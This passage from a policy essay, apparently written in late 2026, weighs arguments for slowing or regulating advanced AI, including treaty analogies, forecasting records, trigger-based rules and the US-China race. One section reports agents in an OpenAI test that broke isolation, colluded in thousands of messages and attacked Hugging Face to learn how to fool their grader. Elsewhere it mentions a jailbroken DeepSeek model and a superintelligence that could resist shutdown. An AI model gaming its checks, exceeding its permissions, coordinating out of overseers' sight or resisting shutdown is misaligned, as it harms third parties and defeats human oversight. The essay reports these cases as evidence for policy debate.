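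Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that a superintelligence also differs from a nuclear weapon, which people control, because it could copy itself and resist being shut down. Browne and Miotti both conclude that no country has an interest in building a superintelligence. If governments believe that, a treaty is an assurance game, in which each country prefers to comply as long as the others do, and decent inspections may be enough to sustain it. But a government that expects to control its own superintelligence has a stronger reason to cheat than any country had with nuclear weapons, because it would hope to dominate everyone else. Enforcement therefore depends partly on whether leaders accept the scientific argument about alignment.

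The **chemical weapons** treaty is a better model for inspecting private industry. Factories use many of the same ingredients for ordinary products and for weapons, much as data centres use the same chips for permitted and forbidden work. Inspectors have learned to visit commercial plants without revealing trade secrets. Members declared 97 weapons factories, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. But many governments thought chemical weapons were of little military use, so they gave up less than they would by limiting AI. The treaty also failed to stop Syria, which joined in 2013. International investigators later found that its air force had used chemical weapons in 2017. Members were reluctant to use their right to request surprise inspections, and none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

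**Biological weapons** are the most discouraging case, and in some ways the most similar to AI research, because a small laboratory and the right knowledge can be enough to make them. The 1972 treaty banned the weapons but provided no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments were suspicious, particularly after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but no senior scientist defected and described the programme until 1989. If 30,000 people worked on it for 15 years, that is one such defection in 450,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret AI project with 500 staff would have about a 0.1% chance of being exposed by a defector each year, compared with 63% in the earlier example.

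The Soviet programme was unusually closed, and it didn't need tens of thousands of imported chips. An AI treaty with inspectors and a chip register would be much harder to evade than the 1972 treaty was. But its supporters should not count on insiders to expose a secret project in a country that punishes them severely.

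## The objection that regulation is premature

Many opponents of AI regulation call it premature because nobody has yet built a superintelligence, whereas the lasting limits on nuclear and chemical weapons came only after armies had used them. These opponents may mean that the danger is too distant to need action yet, that people know too little about it to write good rules, or that researchers couldn't make good use of any time they gained.

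### Whether the danger is too distant

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a careful case for patience in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet but to spread as slowly, because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the gain in productivity came about 40 years later, after owners had redesigned their buildings around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's ability from its power, arguing that however clever it is, it needs access to money, machines or networks to do much harm, and that people can withhold that access. They conclude that keeping control of AI does not require drastic policies.

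Narayanan and Kapoor restated this view in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* and planned to finish a book on it in late 2026. That November they published an article with members of the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved, that audits and transparency help, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept some of the milder demands for regulation but object to the stronger ones.

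*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a similar point about the economy. Even if models improve quickly, businesses still have to deal with courts, regulators, old computer systems and wary customers before they can automate much. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) replies that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

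The economic prediction has held up well so far, since AI had not had large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. But slow adoption only protects people from dangers that depend on adoption. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, and the two events that changed opinion most in 2026 both happened inside AI companies.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

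In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both safety organisations.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the program that marked their work operated. Many had received impossible tasks by accident and were looking for a way to fool that program. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. Some also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get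 information for the group.

The attack didn't help the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them had already obtained the right answers by cheating. They kept going because they expected the marking program to check how they got the answers, but it didn't.

Amodei thought a swarm with similar aims and greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor could instead call the incident a preventable industrial accident, since OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers. When OpenAI later tested the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, its tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI also estimated that its monitoring system, which was not running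 on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

These interpretations are compatible. Known safeguards would probably have helped a lot, and a company with strong reasons to use them had left them off. Slow adoption offered no protection, because the most active model was one OpenAI never intended to release.

The investigation is strong evidence that agents can organise themselves without permission, but weaker evidence about why they did so. The investigators concentrated on one week in July. Their roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to read them. Greenblatt (2026) noted in a summary that the agents under investigation only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Nothing in the findings suggests that these agents sought power for its own sake.

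### METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the other event. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main figures, which compare recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

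| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The index under alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

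The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. AP (2026) left out this limit when it reported in its opening sentence that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Progress may be slower on work that needs judgement, such as deciding which research questions are worth asking. Outsiders also can't check most of the key evidence because Anthropic redacted it, and METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations.

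Kwa, a METR researcher, had already found signs of acceleration in public data (Kwa 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some colleagues at METR disagreed. Because experiments also need compute, doubling researchers' output would speed up software progress by only about 46% under Tadepalli's formula if compute stayed the same.

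The acceleration is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. A dangerous ability that was five years away at the old pace would be 3.6 years away at 1.4 times that pace, 2.5 years away at twice the pace, and 1.7 years away at three times the pace. Even the smallest of these speedups matters to a government that needs three years to write a law and hire inspectors.

### How past forecasts turned out

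Claims that the danger is distant are forecasts, so the track record of similar forecasts is relevant. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of such forecasts, including his own.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
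| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large ones yet | No large ones yet |

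Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in 6 to 18 months.

Some forecasts predicted faster AI progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the quantities their AI 2027 scenario had predicted were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd's article puts the pace at 70–90%, which still makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts.

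The misses are less independent than they look in the table. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd says many of his own forecasts were too slow because he assumed it might not. One mistake about the trend could therefore explain several of the misses. The forecasts are a good reason to distrust anyone who confidently says that powerful AI is decades away, but they were about abilities and sales, so they don't show that it will be dangerous.

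### Whether people know enough to write good rules

Someone who believes the danger is close might still think lawmakers would regulate it badly. Frazier, who wants state AI laws to have expiry dates, points to legislators in Utah and Washington who want AI companion apps to remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are talking to an AI. Nobody knows whether this helps, and people who see constant reminders may start to ignore important ones. He also cites Amodei's own warning that lawmakers can easily regulate the wrong things while AI is changing so fast.

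Waiting to learn more about a technology before regulating it makes it harder to control. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to steer when it is new, but at that stage nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are known, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

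Manufacturers introduced chemicals called CFCs around 1930 as a safe way to cool refrigerators, and no government had any reason to ban them then. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, but by then refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans all over the world relied on them. Governments agreed on a treaty to limit CFCs in 1987, and it worked largely because industry could make substitutes.

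AI companies have grown much faster than the CFC industry did, so AI may be easy to steer only for a short time. Waiting may not give regulators better knowledge of AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A government that waits could have to regulate a stronger industry using worse measurements.

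Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. A reporting requirement with an expiry date is easy to correct, and so is a temporary limit on research compute. A detailed legal standard for how developers must train their models is harder to correct, because companies will build their methods around it. Publishing a dangerous model can't be reversed. Limited knowledge is therefore a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a poor one against inspections and incident reports, which would provide some of the missing information.

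### A break-even calculation

Suppose delaying AI for a year causes a loss of 1 unit and a disaster causes a loss of 100. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point, since 1% of 100 is 1. Lowering the chance from 10% to 8% prevents a loss of 2 units on average, twice the loss from the delay. Lowering it from 10% to 9.5% prevents a loss of only half a unit, so the delay isn't worthwhile.

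Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the risk of disaster, not on how high the risk is to begin with. People who argue publicly about whether the risk is 5% or 50% often overlook this. Someone who puts the risk at 3% should accept a delay that would cut it to 1%, while someone who puts it at 50% should reject a delay that wouldn't reduce it.

Both sides dispute the inputs:

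- **The cost of a disaster.** A person who fears extinction might say 10,000 units, in which case the delay only has to lower the chance by 0.01 points. A person who expects nothing worse than a major cyberattack might say 10 units, which raises the requirement to 10 points.
- **The cost of delay.** This depends on what AI would have achieved in that year, including any lives it would have saved.
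- **The change in risk.** Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research would help. Some opponents think a delay would increase the risk, by letting less careful developers take the lead.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. This is a serious problem for the calculation. If extinction counts as a loss of 10,000 units, a guess that delay lowers the risk by 0.02 points justifies delay, and an equally unreliable guess that delay raises the risk by the same amount justifies hurrying. But unreliable estimates don't show that the risk is zero, so they can't justify doing nothing either. The calculation is most useful for identifying which of its three inputs people disagree about.

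### Whether extra time could be used well

Amodei objected to the 2023 call for a pause because he thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. His question about any pause was always what people would do with the extra time. He calls today's models, by contrast, "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, although early models were more useful than he suggests. In October 2023, Anthropic researchers published a method for identifying understandable concepts inside a tiny language model. By May 2024 they had applied it to one of the company's commercial models.

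The argument is much weaker when applied to institutions, which take years to build. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and some of its duties won't apply until 2028. California lawmakers debated SB 1047 in 2024, but the state had no frontier AI law in force until 2026. Chips that could report their use and resist tampering by a government might take two to five years to develop. If governments had begun that work in 2023, they might have such chips by now. These delays show that governments should have started preparing in 2023, but preparing didn't require companies to pause. Governments could have hired inspectors and paid for hardware research while companies kept training models.

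Lifland makes the opposite objection, that the year or two Amodei hopes to gain is too short. He doesn't believe researchers are that close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, and thinks it will take many years of slower development. If he is right, Amodei's plan would use the time well but gain far too little of it. The two disagree about how hard alignment is, and neither can settle that by calculation.

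Amodei thinks slowing down became worthwhile after 2023, once models could act independently, deceive people and help build their successors. A law passed in 2023 could have listed those conditions and taken effect when models met them.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

A trigger-based rule takes effect only when a model reaches a specified ability or a specified kind of incident occurs. It appeals to people who disagree about the danger, because those who think the danger is remote expect it never to take effect.

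To see when a trigger is better than acting immediately, suppose again that a year's delay does 1 unit of harm and a disaster does 100. If the danger is real, the delay lowers the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points, which prevents 20 units of expected harm. A government can delay AI now, or wait for a trigger that would cause a delay only if the danger is real, but might not go off in time.

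| Chance that the danger is real | Average gain from delaying now | Average gain from a perfect trigger | Failure rate above which delaying now is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.9 | 47% |
| 25% | 4 | 4.75 | 16% |
| 50% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |

In the first row, delaying now always loses 1 unit and saves 20 one time in ten, for an average net gain of 1. The trigger loses 1 and saves 20 only when the danger is real, so its average net gain is 1.9. It can fail almost half the time and still be the better choice. But if the danger has an even chance of being real, a trigger that fails more than about one time in 20 is worse than delaying now. The evidence from 2026 therefore made triggers more urgent and made it more important that they work.

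Anthropic's experience shows how an ability trigger can go wrong. Its safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's February report, partly because it relied on a staff survey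 with too few respondents and imprecise questions.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. If the July models had already crossed the threshold, the announcement came about four months late.

The company didn't need to lie for this to happen, because the threshold fell within the range of uncertainty. A law would have to say who has the burden of proof, which matters more than whether the threshold is 1.9 or 2.1. For example, METR's benchmark estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A rule that takes effect unless a company can show that its acceleration is below 2 would take effect here, because the top of the interval is above 2. A rule that requires regulators to show that the acceleration is above 2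 would not, because the bottom of the interval is below 2.

OpenAI took weeks to understand its own incidents, even though incidents seem easier to notice than abilities. In late May, a team there saw agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet without permission. On 5 July the company opened a security investigation into an outage the agents had caused, but the people leading it didn't realise how significant the messages were. Testing resumed, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI's security system flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, about eight weeks after the first sightings.

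OpenAI has since made its internal trigger stricter. When its monitors send one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A law could also make pausing the default. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR also wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst of them. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

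If the law automatically required a slowdown whenever a company reported an incident, companies could become less willing to investigate strange behaviour or invite outsiders in, because a slowdown would be expensive. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged being aware, while drafting their report, that it might discourage companies from inviting independent researchers, and this influenced some of their editing and redaction decisions. Legislators could reduce the problem by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself and by letting embedded evaluators report directly to the government.

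A trigger also has to become law before it is needed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, thought the prospects for federal legislation within a few months were grim, though not hopeless, and were more optimistic about the states. A report that Newsom commissioned proposed giving California the power to cap recursive self-improvement and to order emergency shutdowns when catastrophe is imminent. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations from January. Even a bill passed early in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. Hashim and colleagues quote the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who saw perhaps a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course.

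Without such a law, a disaster might trigger regulation instead. The forecaster Nate Silver predicted, with medium confidence, that one major AI disruption to something like banking or aviation would rapidly change what politicians are willing to do. Congress might then act within days, but it would write the rules in a panic, which is when the badly designed laws Frazier warns about are most likely.

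Legislators can allow for slow detection by setting the threshold well below the dangerous level. METR's assessment at Anthropic alone took eleven weeks. If it takes six months to confirm that a model has crossed the threshold and to enforce a limit, and the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, that length would grow about 2.8-fold in the meantime. The threshold would therefore have to be about a third of the length considered dangerous.

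## The objection that slowing helps rival countries

Even a well-timed law would bind only companies in the country that passed it. Opponents of an American slowdown therefore argue that it would hand the lead in AI to China. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Frontier AI gives a country military and economic power.
2. If one country slows down and another does not, the country that slows loses its lead.
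3. The new leader decides how governments use AI and how much care developers take.
4. China is authoritarian and its AI companies are less careful, so a slowdown would leave everyone worse off.

The fullest version of this objection comes from Anthropic, which now favours slowing. Its paper *2028* (2026), which appeared four months before Amodei's September essay, argues that armed forces can put a new AI ability to use within weeks. The paper's best example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026, and it helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have exploited flaws like these before anyone repaired them.

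A lead of a few months in AI matters a lot in cyberwarfare, but less for weapons that have to be manufactured. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that AI-driven drones also need minerals, components, energy and trained engineers, and that one country could lead in robotics while another has the best AI models.

Anthropic also argues that dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI may remove that need. As evidence that Chinese developers are less careful, it notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are good evidence that Chinese companies do less to prevent misuse. They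 are little evidence of which country is more likely to lose control of a model, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American.

### Who makes the argument in Washington

Republican leaders who worried about losing the AI lead to China drew different conclusions. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Reuters reports on two of them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought AI companies should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. Amodei explicitly agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, so believing in the danger doesn't settle whether to slow down.

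Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with calls for a slowdown two days before Amodei's essay, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Huang also uses competition with China as an argument against export controls. In 2025 he called the American limits on chip sales a failure, and later that year told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race. He argues that America stays ahead by getting developers everywhere to use its technology. Nvidia would sell more chips under Huang's policy, just as Anthropic would face weaker competitors under Amodei's.

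President Trump's tone softened between September and November 2026. On 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" and blamed warnings about AI on "negative forces" (Stanciuc, *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*, 2026). The next day he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Before meeting Xi Jinping on 24 September, he said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But officials from the two countries had just held their first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

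By November Trump was telling CBS, "I don't mind guardrails." Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he was open to working on them with Democrats but did not want rules that put America in "a deep second position" behind China. He said China had no such restrictions, which is wrong. Since 2023 China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, although those rules mostly concern political content rather than losing control of AI.

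On 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump said his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". The same day, he and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not agree on how to define it. Trump had moved from dismissing the danger to accepting unspecified safeguards, but he kept the condition that America stay ahead.

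### How far ahead the United States is

Researchers measure a lead in months by finding when the leader's models first performed as well as the rival's best model does now. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. Digital Today reported that the model did about as well on nine benchmarks as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. CAISI therefore put DeepSeek's model about eight months behind.

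Other estimates are similar. In May, Anthropic said the American lead was at least several months, and in August the German broadcaster DW put it at "just a few months". Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found that the best model anyone can download scored about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. This compares downloadable models with closed ones rather than one country with another, but the strongest downloadable models are Chinese.

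Release dates can give a wrong estimate of the lead, because companies wait different lengths of time before releasing a model. If OpenAI had held GPT-5 back for three months and DeepSeek had held its model back for one, the real lead would have been ten months instead of eight.

Some sources give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look small. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%. But if an American model scores 90% on a test and a Chinese model scores 3% less, or 87.3%, the Chinese model makes 27% more mistakes. Percentages from different tests also can't be combined into a trend.

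A common scale such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* can be used to convert a gap in ability into a lead in time. The best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a seven-point gap is a six-month lead. If progress doubles in speed, the same gap is a three-month lead. Someone who keeps a six-month lead while progress speeds up therefore has a bigger advantage in ability than before.

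The United States is much further ahead in compute. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study that found the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimated, and that each country's compute grows by a factor of 2.8. Together these trends would multiply what developers can do by about 8.4 a year. At that rate, an elevenfold advantage in compute would give a lead of 13 or 14 months, while an eight-month lead corresponds to only a fourfold advantage. This rough calculation suggests that Chinese companies have more compute than Huawei's output implies or some other way of keeping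 up.

### How much of the lead a slowdown would cost

If the leader runs at half speed for a year while the rival continues at full speed, the leader makes six months of progress and the rival makes twelve, so the lead shrinks by six months. If the rival slows to three-quarters speed because it partly depends on copying the leader, it makes nine months of progress and the lead shrinks by only three months. In general, the lead shrinks by the length of the slowdown multiplied by the difference in speed. The table starts from an eight-month American lead.

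| American speed | Chinese speed | After one year | Lead is gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Full | US ahead by 2 months | 16 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | US ahead by 5 months | 32 months |
| Half | Half | US ahead by 8 months | Never |
| Stopped | Full | China ahead by 4 months | 8 months |
| Stopped | Three-quarters | China ahead by 1 month | Nearly 11 months |

These figures are months of progress at full speed. After the year in the top row, comparing release dates would show a four-month lead, because the slower American companies would have taken four months to make their last two months of progress. Comparing release dates, the usual measure, therefore overstates the lead after a slowdown.

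The strength of this objection depends heavily on how long the delay is. Gould and Bostock expected a 60-day waiting period to cause a 126-day delay. That is about half of an eight-month lead, so America would stay ahead even if China didn't slow at all. The year's delay expected from a 15% cap on research compute is longer than the whole lead. The objection is therefore fairly weak against Amodei's waiting period and strong against a tight cap or a long pause by one country.

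### Whether Chinese companies depend on copying

The main form of copying is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to TokenFeed's *Anthropic warns Washington win the AI race or lose the ending*. Anthropic also quotes a former researcher at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who said Chinese laboratories used distillation to avoid building their own supplies of data. China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless.

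The number of exchanges is evidence that copying happened, but not of how much it sped up the three companies. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (word fragments), the total would be 32 billion. DeepSeek trained an earlier model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 450 times as many. Copied answers on that scale can't replace ordinary training data, but they could still matter in the later stages of training, where developers use much less data and its quality is more important.

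There is also evidence that Chinese companies have skill of their own. Bloomberg Intelligence reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, topped a global ranking for coding by AI agents in June. It's hard for a company to reach first place only by imitating lower-ranked models. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic said in Senate testimony in 2025 that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and compute, and meaningfully lagged only on compute. So three-quarters speed is a reasonable guess for a country that relies partly on copying, but nobody has measured it.

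A slowdown also wouldn't reduce copying immediately, because a company that is eight months behind can keep learning from existing models. If a Chinese company got access to a new American model through a false account, it could use the model for research right away, since Amodei's waiting period wouldn't apply to the company.

### Slowing at home while restricting chips

Amodei's answer is to slow down only as far as the lead allows and to make the lead longer. In February 2025, he had already told ChinaTalk that export controls could help America build a lead and that it could then use part of that lead, such as six months out of two years, to work on safety. This fits Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, in which a team can be careful in proportion to its lead.

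In September, Anthropic's CEO asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling, distillation and the use of data centres abroad. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as expecting these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Anthropic's target in May was a lead of 12 to 24 months.

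Existing export controls have large gaps. Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reported trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At roughly $31,000 each, that is about 96,000 chips, which could in a month train a model above the American legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic cites reports that ByteDance and Alibaba train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia, which was possible because export law covered selling chips but not renting time on them. In November the American government moved to limit this kind of remote access in several countries, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

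Tadepalli's formula roughly indicates how tight the controls would have to be. If labour stays the same, slowing Chinese software progress to three-quarters speed takes a 47% cut in research compute, and slowing it to half speed takes a 79% cut. New controls mostly affect future purchases, so a cut that large could take years, while a slowdown at home starts to shrink America's lead immediately. If Washington wants to offset a slowdown this way, it should tighten the controls first.

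Restrictions can also make a rival more hostile. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI, if it thought American companies were close to AGI. China could see a growing American lead as a sign that it had little time left to act.

### How China has responded

China's official statements have been short. When reporters asked about the slowdown proposals on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would harm global governance of AI. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that America wanted "technological hegemony in AI". But the Global Times article Stan cites describes a ministry statement made days before the essay, in reply to the accusations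 of distillation, so the remark may not have been about slowing down.

In November, China's official statements put more weight on safety. Its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Neither the agency's promises nor Xi's call commits China to slowing AI development.

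The charge that a slowdown is meant to contain China comes mainly from commentators. Global Times, a newspaper run by the Communist Party, quoted several. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that companies finding it harder to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down, and predicted that none of them would. Xiang Ligang accused Amodei of asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Li Yuhua, in a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, compared a joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host planned to kill his guest. Li expected American methods of testing models and monitoring compute to become the international standard and limit China's ability to catch up.

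The commentators are partly right, since Amodei says openly that he wants a larger American lead. Even without new controls, a slowdown that applied equally to both countries would keep China in second place for longer. If both developed AI at half speed, China would need 16 months instead of eight to reach today's American level. Beijing would want something in return, and the obvious concession is looser chip controls, but Amodei wants tighter ones.

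A motive to contain China doesn't make the danger imaginary, though, and Qiushi, a leading Communist Party theory journal, has described it in strong terms. In November 2026, its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is a better guide than a Global Times quotation to what the leadership is willing to discuss, but it isn't official policy.

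Some Chinese researchers feel the same pressure as their American counterparts. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translated a personal blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who wrote that if he stopped working, other companies' models would still advance and end his career just the same. He added that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

### Pausing first and negotiating

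The AI Futures Project would test China's intentions before assuming that it is determined to race. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race, while the government tried to slow China down. Altman has also called for a compact between the United States and China, as Gonzalez (2026) noted in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*.

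Lifland argues that America's lead over China is far too short to allow the many years of slower development he considers necessary. Chip controls can't extend it enough either, since even Anthropic hopes for a lead of only one or two years. If he is right, America can't get enough time without China's agreement.

The short lead is also the plan's main weakness. The talks that produced the first Soviet-American limits on strategic weapons took two and a half years, from 1969 to 1972. If America stopped completely and China continued, an eight-month lead would disappear long before talks of that length ended. China could also deliberately prolong them. A fixed end date would limit the loss. A three-month pause, for example, would leave five months of the lead. It might show whether China was interested, but three months is very little time to agree on inspections.

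### Whether winning would be safe

Some critics reject the idea that the winner of an AI race would be safe. Bauschard wants America to keep enough military and economic strength to deter China, but he thinks Amodei contradicts himself. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, yet his argument about China assumes that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. If AI becomes powerful enough to make factories, alliances and energy supplies irrelevant, there is no obvious reason to expect Washington to still control it.

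Amodei can reply that it matters who leads, because the danger depends on how carefully the developer works. That is a fair answer if a careful winner could control its AI, but it is a poor reason to race, because racing leaves less time for the care that is supposed to make an American win better.

A hypothetical example shows how much of its lead a country should be willing to risk. A safe American win scores 100 and a disaster scores 0. If America races, it has a 90% chance of winning. The chance of disaster is 30% if America races and wins, and 40% if China wins. Slowing makes American AI safer but increases the chance that China wins. The table shows how likely America must be to keep its lead for slowing to be the better choice.

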